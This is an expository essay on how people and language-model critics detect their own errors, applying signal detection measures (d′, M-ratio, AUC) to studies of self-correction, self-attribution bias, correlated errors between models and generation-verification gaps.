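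Starting in the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt showed that people reliably notice their own errors in simple timed tasks without feedback. They noticed fewer when the stimulus was shorter or when the next one came soon after the response, which fits the idea that catching an error takes further processing. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee's votes coming in after it has announced a decision.

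People can correct an error without noticing that they made it. Corrections can begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people make them even when told not to. Reporting an error is slower, and distractions disrupt it more easily. In tasks where people must look away from a target that suddenly appears, they may correct all their mistaken glances but notice only half of them. Likewise, an AI critic may produce a better answer without having detected that the first one was wrong, as when Naik's critics filled a gap in a proof and then passed the proof.

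People's reports of their own errors also depend on how sure they need to be before admitting one. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people compared the brightness of two stimuli under time pressure and then said whether they had been right. Payments encouraged them to admit errors more readily in some blocks than in others. The results fitted well with a model in which people report an error when their confidence in their answer falls below a threshold, which they can move. The number of errors someone admits to is therefore a poor measure of how many they could detect.

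Evidence that arrives after the answer can push the M-ratio above 1. To illustrate the post-decision model in Fleming and Daw's paper with made-up numbers, suppose someone's first impression has a d′ of 1, which makes 69% of their answers right. The person then gets an equally good, independent sample of evidence and adds it to the first.

Out of 1,000 answers, about 309 are wrong. For 141 of those, the combined evidence now favours the other option, so the person can tell that the answer was probably a mistake. The evidence also turns against 72 of the 691 right answers. If the person reports high confidence whenever the combined evidence still supports the answer, 90% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones get high confidence. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 2.2 to produce those ratings, so

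M-ratio = 2.2 / 1 = 2.2

This exaggerates how much the person has learned, because the combined evidence has a d′ of only about 1.4. The ideal observer in the fit never has reason to think its own answer is probably wrong. Matching a person who does requires giving the ideal observer far more evidence than that person has.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) found that M-ratio depended on how much evidence people required before responding, so it can change with how hastily they answer. The pattern appeared in simulations, in experiments where people were told to favour speed or accuracy, and in four datasets with no such instruction. The paper proposes a replacement, v-ratio, that takes the timing of decisions into account.

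### A second, partly independent signal

Fleming and Daw propose a more general explanation. In their model, one internal signal determines a person's answer and a second informs their confidence in it. The signals share some of their errors, and either can be noisier than the other. The person judges the answer by combining the second signal with knowledge of which answer they gave and how reliable their answers usually are.

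In the model's introductory example, one person makes decisions and another rates the chance that each was right. The calculation is the same when one person does both. The main difference is that two signals in one person's head will probably share more errors than signals in two people's heads.

Suppose each signal has a d′ of 1 and their errors are independent. An answer based on the first signal is right 69% of the time, so if the second signal favours neither option, confidence should still be 69%. The person should judge the answer wrong only if the second signal favours the other option strongly enough to outweigh that 69% chance. This happens for about 38% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If all the other answers get high confidence, meta-d′ and the M-ratio are both about 2, even though neither signal is better than the other.

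If the two signals are identical, the person never detects an error and the M-ratio is 1. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the person catches fewer mistakes as the signals come to share more of their errors, even if task accuracy and the quality of the second signal stay the same. Extra noise in the second signal also makes self-monitoring worse, and enough of it brings the M-ratio below 1. At the other extreme, someone could answer at close to chance and still know which answers were right, which psychologists call "blind insight".

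Unlike the simpler models, this one predicts that people monitor themselves better when they rate their confidence after answering than before, because an answer carries information about the signal that produced it. Siedlecka and colleagues found this difference in an experiment where people decided whether a word solved an anagram. Fleming and Daw learned of this result only after they had run their simulations. It fits their model, but people who rated their confidence after answering may also have had longer to think.

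Calibration can also fail on its own in the model. Fleming and Daw kept the signals fixed and changed only how reliable the simulated person believed them to be, which produced both overconfidence and underconfidence.

An M-ratio above 1 can come from a second signal, but it can also come from late evidence, as in the model by Barrett and colleagues, or from estimation error, as Maniscalco and Lau suggested. Fleming and Daw reply that values above 1 are routine in human data. Estimation error remains a serious possibility for individual people tested on a few dozen trials.

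### Whether the unskilled can tell that they are wrong

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the best-known claim that self-monitoring depends on skill. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with the lowest scores on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated how well they had done. They argued that the knowledge unskilled people lack is also what they would need to recognise their mistakes. This is close to the view that a critic can recognise a wrong answer only if it could work out the right one itself.

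Critics of the claim reply that the same pattern can appear when everyone is equally good at judging themselves. Suppose people's ratings of their own performance correlate with their scores at only 0.3, and everyone rates themselves half a standard deviation too high. The lowest-scoring quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Their average self-rating will be

0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.5 ≈ +0.12

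In this example, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by about 1.4 standard deviations. The top quarter scores an average of 1.27 standard deviations above the mean but rates itself at 0.88, so it underestimates itself by about 0.4. The example gives everyone the same bias and the same amount of error. The low scorers look much less self-aware because of regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated.

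In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths modelled both explanations on large samples and concluded that low performers are less sensitive to evidence about whether they are right. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) collected a confidence rating on every trial and compared people's d′ with their meta-d′, M-ratio and overall confidence. It presents its results as empirical evidence that refutes the double-burden account.

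These conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. Even an ideal observer has a lower type 2 AUC when its d′ is low, so by that measure unskilled people are bound to be worse at spotting their errors. The double-burden account is more interesting if it means they also make poorer use of the evidence they have, which would lower their M-ratio.

The online game offers a small test of that stronger claim. The game adjusted its difficulty to keep everyone at about 71% correct, so more skilled players faced harder questions. On the memory task, players who reached harder levels had slightly lower M-ratios, the opposite of what the double-burden account predicts. The perceptual task showed no clear relationship between level and M-ratio.

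The same study shows why a person's overall self-rating is a poor guide to their confidence in particular answers. Players also rated themselves against everyone else, first on how well they expected to do and later on how well they had done. These ratings declined with age, but performance and M-ratio did not. Much of the Dunning–Kruger dispute concerns such overall ratings, whereas someone using a critic needs to know which verdicts to doubt.

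### People and AI critics

The human studies give good reason to measure a critic's self-monitoring separately from its skill, but they can't establish that the two are separate in language models. This is harder to test in models than in people, because psychologists can correlate scores across hundreds of people, while a researcher might have only ten models, several of them trained on similar data or on one another's outputs. Even if the ten were independent, an observed correlation of 0.6 between skill and M-ratio would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89.

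Most of the human studies asked people to choose between two options, but a critic usually looks at one answer and reports whether it contains an error. Mazancieux and colleagues avoided such yes-or-no tasks because self-monitoring may differ between the two responses. In earlier experiments, people's confidence was less informative when they said something was absent than when they said it was present. If critics show the same asymmetry, their confidence will be less useful when they pass an answer than when they flag one, and the errors they miss are all in answers they passed. Fitting meta-d′ separately to flags and passes would test for this asymmetry.

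Human mechanisms are a weaker guide to language models, because a person's brain keeps working on a question after the response, whereas a language model does no more work on an answer unless it produces more text. Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios from 0.65 to 0.90 in language models, which is within the range of human averages. This overlap is little evidence that people and models monitor themselves in similar ways, because human averages vary widely, from 0.55 to 1.08 for perception alone.

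Yeung and Summerfield doubt that findings from brief, isolated decisions will extend even to everyday human behaviour, where each choice leads into the next. Checking a proof or a long program is even less like judging dots. The two-signal model generalises more easily because its mathematics applies to any judge with partly independent evidence about an answer. It predicts that a critic will catch fewer errors the more its mistakes overlap with the generator's.

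Few studies compare people and models on the same questions. In *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024) gave two people and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 20 questions from a mock exam for professional coaches. For each question, the people and models chose the best and worst of several responses to a client and rated their confidence in each choice. Pavlović and colleagues conclude that the models outperformed the people on every measure of metacognition.

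The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The people and models all chose the best response every time, so there were no errors with which to test whether they were less confident when wrong. On the worst responses, the people were right 30% of the time and the models 40%, but both groups were about as confident when wrong as when right. The paper also reports that the people's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 74 percentage points, which is impossible with 30% accuracy because their average confidence would have to be 104%. GPT-4 also helped write the questions.

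## Judging one's own answers and judging another's

Checking one's own answer is a different test from checking someone else's. A model has already used its evidence to produce its answer, so reviewing the same evidence will usually lead it to the same conclusion. Another model's answer may rest on different evidence, and if the two answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a model chooses between two options and its evidence has a d′ of 2, so it is right 84% of the time. If it reviews its choices with the same evidence, that evidence always favors the option it chose, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of at most 0.80. If a second model reviews the same choices with equally good but independent evidence, it catches 84% of the mistakes, wrongly flags 16% of the right answers and has an AUC of 0.92. The second model is a better reviewer because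 it makes different mistakes, even though it is no better at the task. The two-signal model of how people notice their own errors relies on the same principle.

The limit is looser for open-ended questions. A model may give its best guess at an obscure name a probability of only 20%, so it can flag the guess as probably wrong without learning anything new. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer that they would rate below another, and a second look can catch these slips too. But to find an error in an answer it was confident about, the model needs new evidence, such as a test result, or new computation, such as a fresh attempt at the problem.

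### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, solved word problems, wrote short programs and filled in missing words. The researchers then showed each model one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True".

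Larger models were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones on almost every task. Answers that the largest model gave more than a 50% chance of being "True" were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without labelled examples, calibration was poor and the probabilities were typically close to 50%. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the AUC, so the probabilities had already helped separate right answers from wrong ones even when their values were misleading.

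Judgments of short answers also improved when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. A model asked for the third US president might answer Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Seeing the list makes it easier to reject Monroe. Generating the extra attempts takes additional computation. Seeing them helped less with programs and word problems.

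Kadavath and colleagues expected models to find their own answers especially hard to judge. As support, they report that models of every size found smaller models' answers easier to classify. But this means a small model found its own answers easier to judge than a large model's, so the result is better evidence that stronger models make subtler mistakes. The models also sampled their answers at random, so some of their success in judging those answers probably came from catching slips caused by the sampling.

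Another experiment tested whether such estimates reflect self-knowledge or only the general difficulty of a question. The researchers took two models of the same size, built from different data, and trained each to predict whether it could answer a trivia question. Each model gave itself a higher average chance on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right. The difference was 5.5 points for one model and 6.8 for the other. The estimates therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

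### Asking a model to correct itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the earlier one. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again in light of the review. The model went through this process up to twice, without outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

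| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Grade-school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Grade-school maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Grade-school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

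Accuracy fell in every row, although some drops were small. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's four-point loss in maths after one review is a net loss of eight questions.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but their experiments used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing would produce most of this gain. The questions have five options, so a model that started at 75.8% and picked an untried option at random after each mistake would reach about 88% in two rounds.

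Both results can be true because the two papers measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues measured how well a model's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy after revision also depends on how readily the model flags answers, how many were wrong initially, and whether the replacements are better. Suppose a model answers 95.5% of questions correctly, as GPT-4 did in maths, and then flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, which is a respectable d′ of 2.1. If half of its replacement answers are right, then out of 1,000 questions it fixes 18 mistakes and replaces about 48 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy drops to about 92.5%.

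The wording of the review prompt also mattered. On the common-sense questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 84% to 81.5% after one review when it was told that the answer could be correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell to 74.5% when it was asked to determine whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. A change in the model's threshold for judging an answer wrong could explain much of that difference.

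Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to the maths problems, and compared this form of self-criticism with a majority vote over separate attempts. A single attempt was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% and voting reached 88.2%. Extra computation helped in both cases, but it helped more when the model solved the problem again than when it discussed its earlier solutions.

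### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split self-correction into two rates. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that the answer is still right after a second look if it was right at first. The critique score, CS, is the chance that it becomes right if it was wrong at first. Accuracy after the second look is then

new accuracy = old accuracy × CL + (1 − old accuracy) × CS

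After GPT-4 Turbo revised its answers on grade-school maths, its accuracy was 0.936 × 0.968 + 0.064 × 0.239, or 92.1%, down from 93.6%. It fixed almost a quarter of its mistakes and lost only 3% of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell because it had so few mistakes to fix. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, even though it lost 8% of its right answers.

CS is not the same as the hit rate, because a model can notice a mistake and replace it with another. On yes-or-no questions, however, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If every reply is a yes or a no, CS is the hit rate and 1 − CL is the false-alarm rate, so d′ and c follow from the published figures. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama 3 8B on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ:

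| Prompt | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 29.8% | 14.0% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Encourages confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Encourages criticism | 62.3% | 45.4% | 0.43 | −0.10 |

The prompts shifted the criterion a lot, but sensitivity stayed low. The critical prompt doubled the share of mistakes the model fixed but lowered accuracy from about 62% to 58%.

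Sensitivity differed between models. When the prompt only repeated the question, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.3 for Qwen2.5-72B and zero for DeepSeek's 7B model, which changed 1.2% of its right answers and 1.2% of its wrong ones.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't recognise the error or because it doesn't look for one. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error in the user's message in one version and in the model's own reply in the other. In the second version, the model continues from the error as if it had just written it. The test records how often the model then reaches the right answer.

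The "blind spot" is the proportion of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 had these results:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
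| Grade-school maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

The model's average blind spot was 41.4%, compared with 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering. The model could often reach the right answer when the same error came from a user, so lack of knowledge can't explain why it failed to correct the error in its own answer.

The difference could still come from sensitivity, threshold or both, because every answer in the test is wrong. On grade-school maths, the open-weight models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18% when it was in their own reply. For illustration, these percentages can be treated as hit rates. If the models would reject 5% of correct solutions from either source, d′ falls from 2.8 for the user's errors to 0.7 for their own. But if they would reject 30%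 of correct solutions from a user and only 0.5% of their own, d′ is 1.7 for both and only the threshold differs. Telling these possibilities apart would require testing the models on correct solutions from both sources.

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% and raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 18% to 80%. Tsui also altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to resemble those it had when the error came from a user, which raised its accuracy on these problems from 2% to as much as 31%. Either remedy may have helped the model recognise the error, or only made it more likely to reconsider whatever it had written.

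Most of the errors also came from simple rules, GPT-4.1 or earlier language models rather than from the model being tested, which could often have avoided them. When Tsui instead showed small models their own mistakes as a user's work, they reached the right answer only 4% to 11% of the time. Some of those problems were very hard, but after Tsui removed the hardest ones from one set, the rate there was still only 10% to 13%. For these models, moving an answer to a user's message did not make up for a lack of better evidence about the problem.

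Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89% with it on, averaged over the three tests. Results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models, which often rework a problem before answering.

### Reviewing code in the same conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that includes both right and wrong work. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. A model rated its fix in a new conversation where the user presented it, in the turn after writing it, or in the same reply.

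The ratings separated working fixes from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the following turn and 0.89 in the same reply. If the signal detection assumptions hold, these correspond to d′ values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. The models became both more lenient and worse at telling working fixes from failing ones, because they raised their ratings of failing fixes more than those of working ones. An equal shift for all fixes would have left the AUC unchanged.

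When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes that GPT-5 had written, its AUC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own, so the position of the code alone does not explain the loss. Models were most lenient toward work they had actually written. But telling a model in a new conversation that it or another model had written some code made little difference. In tests with insecure code, the average risk ratings under these labels were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

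The AUC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for models judging their own work. The models had written each fix in a single attempt, so a separate review gave them a chance to do further reasoning. Some failing fixes may also have been easy to spot. In any case, the result is evidence against a fixed limit on how well a model can judge its own answers, and it suggests that starting the review in a new conversation is an easy improvement.

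Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on its leniency toward insecure code. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsui's results for reasoning models, because solving a problem after an error and rating finished work are different tasks.

### Knowing when to let someone else answer

Models can also judge themselves before they write an answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a hard trial. A model either answered a question or passed it to a teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. It had seen examples of how well the teammate did. Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions the model could answer.

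If models can tell which questions they would get wrong, they should pass on them. Many of the models Ackerman tested did so to some extent, and newer ones generally did it more. After accounting for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer it was never above 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options, a more direct measure of its uncertainty.

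These correlations may understate how much information the models have about their own errors, because some models hardly ever passed on a question. A few rarely passed even when the teammate had answered every example correctly, and Ackerman suggests that this may explain GPT-5's weak result. Such a model could have useful information about its own errors but not act on it because its threshold for passing is too high.

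In a second game, the prompt told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and the model had to choose a different one. To succeed, it had to work out what it would have said. Its score was how much more often it changed its answer than when the prompt said only that the first reply had been lost. The effect was modest, and in a conference summary of the work, Ackerman (2026) reports that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern on both sets of questions that simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, could not explain. Models that did well in one game did not always do well in the other, so knowing whether one's answer is right and knowing what it would be may be separate skills.

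### Mistakes that critic and generator share

Using a different model as the critic avoids the problem of self-review only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

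Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared training data could explain this, as could wrong options that are tempting to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

The effect on a critic can be large. Suppose the earlier critic, which compares each answer with its own solution, solves 70% of the questions. If it picks the same wrong answer as the generator in a third of the cases where both are wrong, it catches 90% of the generator's errors. If it does so in 60% of those cases, it catches 82%. The false-alarm rate is 30% either way, so d′ falls from 1.8 to 1.4. These figures assume that the critic is no more likely to fail on the questions that the generator gets wrong. If it is,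 it will miss more errors.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it often inflated scores most for models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A critic that reads and assesses each answer might do better, because it could find a bad step or accept a good argument.

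Using a different kind of critic may not remove the shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, reluctance to give top grades and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them.

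Correlated errors also limit the value of adding more critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for averages of correlated measurements gives the same result:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

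With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

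## Comparing critique with generation on one scale

As language models improve, they become better critics, but the answers they have to review improve too. The central dispute about AI critics is whether their sensitivity to errors grows faster than their ability to answer, more slowly, or at the same rate. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2022. Their results conflict partly because most of their measures also depend on the critic's threshold for calling an answer wrong and on how many of the answers are wrong.

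### Early comparisons

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned five language models of different sizes to answer a question, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary said a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

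To put the three abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each one produces:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by how serious a flaw the model's critique of each one identifies. People decide whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.

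Both D and C were higher than G on every task that the models could do at all. On summaries, their lead over G may have grown slightly with model size. D stayed ahead of C by about the same amount at every size, even though people threw out the invalid critiques, which gave C an advantage. The models could therefore detect flaws that their critiques did not describe. D also led C on 3-SAT, but C led on addition and reading comprehension.

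Saunders and colleagues mention that D's lead on summaries might instead have come from the model recognising the writing style of people whose summaries tended to have flaws, without detecting any particular flaw. The human ratings were also incomplete. People found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. A model would have got no credit for detecting a flaw the raters had missed.

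Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built a test called CriticBench from about 3,000 answers to maths problems, programming tasks and questions about common misconceptions. For each question, they sampled one right answer and one convincing wrong one from each model that generated answers. On maths and misconceptions, the small and medium-sized PaLM 2 and LLaMA models they tested judged answers about as well as random guessing. The largest PaLM 2 model did better, but it judged only 54% of the programs correctly.

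These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 they did not show that the models had no sensitivity. An accuracy of 54% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 if the threshold is neutral. But a critic that flags 98% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones also scores 54%, with a d′ of about 0.8.

### The gain from filtering

A more practical measure is how much a model's answers improve when it throws out the ones it judges to be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that remain minus the accuracy of all the answers. They also defined a relative gap, which divides this gain by the largest gain possible:

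gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before

relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy before)

The relative gap was calculated for each question and then averaged across questions. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy has a gap of five percentage points and a relative gap of 0.5, because it has removed half of its errors.

The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. On maths problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but only with some ways of judging. The trend was clear when the model explained its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. In one set of results, where Qwen-2 models scored answers by the probability of the word "Correct", the absolute gap was 3.4 points for the smallest model,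 5.3 and 4.7 for the next two, and 2.4 for the largest.

The gains also depended on the task. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, with Qwen-2 72B improving from about 9% to 26%. On factual questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the training data covered these facts so well that models could produce them as easily as judge them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, since even the largest model answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

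*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same measure with 37 models and nine sets of questions, and its results look less encouraging. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or related models had written, but slightly less likely to accept those from unrelated models.

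Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the errors it can recognise, only those it missed remain, so it could gain little from checking again and still be good at detecting other models' errors.

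### Why the gain is not a measure of sensitivity

Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and a critic with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F discards every answer it flags. Of the original answers, p(1 − F) are right and remain, and (1 − p)(1 − H) are wrong and remain. This gives

relative gap = p(H − F) / [1 − H + p(H − F)]

For any useful critic, this rises with p even if H and F never change. The table shows the results for a critic that always catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones, so its d′ stays at 1.7.

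| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 21 points | 0.23 |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points | 0.47 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.68 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 0.73 |

The absolute gap rises and then falls, while the relative gap keeps rising. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so the trend that Song and colleagues found could appear even if sensitivity stayed the same. The relative gap therefore can't show whether sensitivity changed.

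The gap also grows when a critic is stricter. If the critic in the table lowered its threshold for flagging answers until it caught 95% of wrong ones, it would also flag about 48% of correct ones. At a starting accuracy of 50%, its gap would rise from 30 points to 41 with no change in d′, but it would keep only 28% of the answers instead of 50%. Song and colleagues also found that the gap grew when they required a higher score for an answer to pass. They reported each method at its best threshold.

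A critic that chooses the better of two answers doesn't need a threshold, but the accuracy it adds still depends on the base rate p, the share of questions the model answers correctly. If the critic prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability A, choosing between two independent attempts at a question raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1). A model that is right half the time gains 13 percentage points when A is 0.76. A model that is right 90% of the time gains less than eight points when A is 0.92, even though it is a much better judge. Saunders and colleagues' comparison of G with D has this weakness on tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

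Very high accuracy leaves almost no room to measure what a critic adds. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that three large models got 96.9% of grade-school maths problems right by majority vote over four attempts, and that 99.0% of the problems had at least one right attempt. Even a perfect critic choosing among those attempts could add only 2.1 points.

The most informative result in *Mind the Gap* comes from varying the critic and the generator separately. When the generator, and therefore p, was fixed, larger critics produced larger gaps. This is better evidence that judging improves with scale, although the threshold could still explain part of the increase. When the critic was fixed, stronger generators led to smaller gaps. Harder errors probably explain some of that decline, but the table shows that we should also expect a smaller gap from higher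 accuracy alone.

### Tests on newer models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, gave 29 models the same 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians had marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The paper reports balanced accuracy, B, and a "balanced F1" score, which is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of correct steps accepted. Together, these scores determine both rates:

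B ± √(B² − B × F1)

The next table shows d′ and c, calculated after applying this formula. The calculation assumes that the higher rate is the share of correct steps accepted, which is consistent with the paper's finding that critics were too generous. Swapping the two rates would reverse the sign of c but leave d′ the same.

| Critic | Flags wrong steps | Flags correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
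| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 caught far fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because it had a higher threshold for flagging them. Its sensitivity (d′) was only slightly lower. GPT-4.1 and Llama had both lower sensitivity and higher thresholds. Pandit and colleagues conclude that weak critics cannot catch errors and suggest that judging may require some minimum ability to solve such problems. The d′ values support a milder version of this, since sensitivity was lower in the weaker models but well above zero even in those that passed nearly everything.

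The same paper compares judging with solving by plotting, for each problem, the share of steps a model got right against the share the model later judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that judging is easier. But the two shares are equal even for a critic that approves every step and so catches no errors, because it judges only the right steps correctly. A critic slightly better than that will usually judge a larger share of steps correctly than it got right.

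*Blind Spots* (2026) sampled 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of a set of computer tasks, then had several models score every attempt so that the highest-scoring one could be selected. With many tries, small models came close to the much larger GLM-5.2 at solving the tasks, but they were clearly worse at picking out successful attempts. This suggests that small models' ability to judge lags behind their ability to solve. However, the two scores are not on one scale, because a model with many tries gets credit for a single lucky success, while a critic has to recognise which attempts succeeded.

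*VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a normalised balanced accuracy of 62.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0. Depending on the model, the programs caught 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but also rejected 30% to 79% of valid ones. They erred toward rejection, whereas the critics in *Hard2Verify* erred toward approval. Comparing the two tests only by the share of wrong answers caught would therefore give the misleading impression that critics had improved enormously in a year.

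### Converting scores to d′

Some published scores can be put on a common scale. When a critic sees one right and one wrong answer and must say which is which, it compares two amounts of evidence. Their average difference is d′. Each amount has a spread of 1, so the difference between them has a spread of √2, and

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

A critic's accuracy on pairs equals the area under its ROC curve. The same critic looks better on paired tests than when it judges answers one by one. With a d′ of 2, it is right 92% of the time on pairs, but at most 84% of the time on single answers when half of them are wrong. Kwok and colleagues raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% by using a finer scoring scale, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.87 to 1.07. The true rise may be smaller, because a coarse scale produces more ties, and ties should count as half right in this conversion.

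Answering a multiple-choice question is a similar task with more alternatives. If the model picks the option with the most evidence in its favour, and the m − 1 wrong options are equally tempting and independent, its accuracy is

∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

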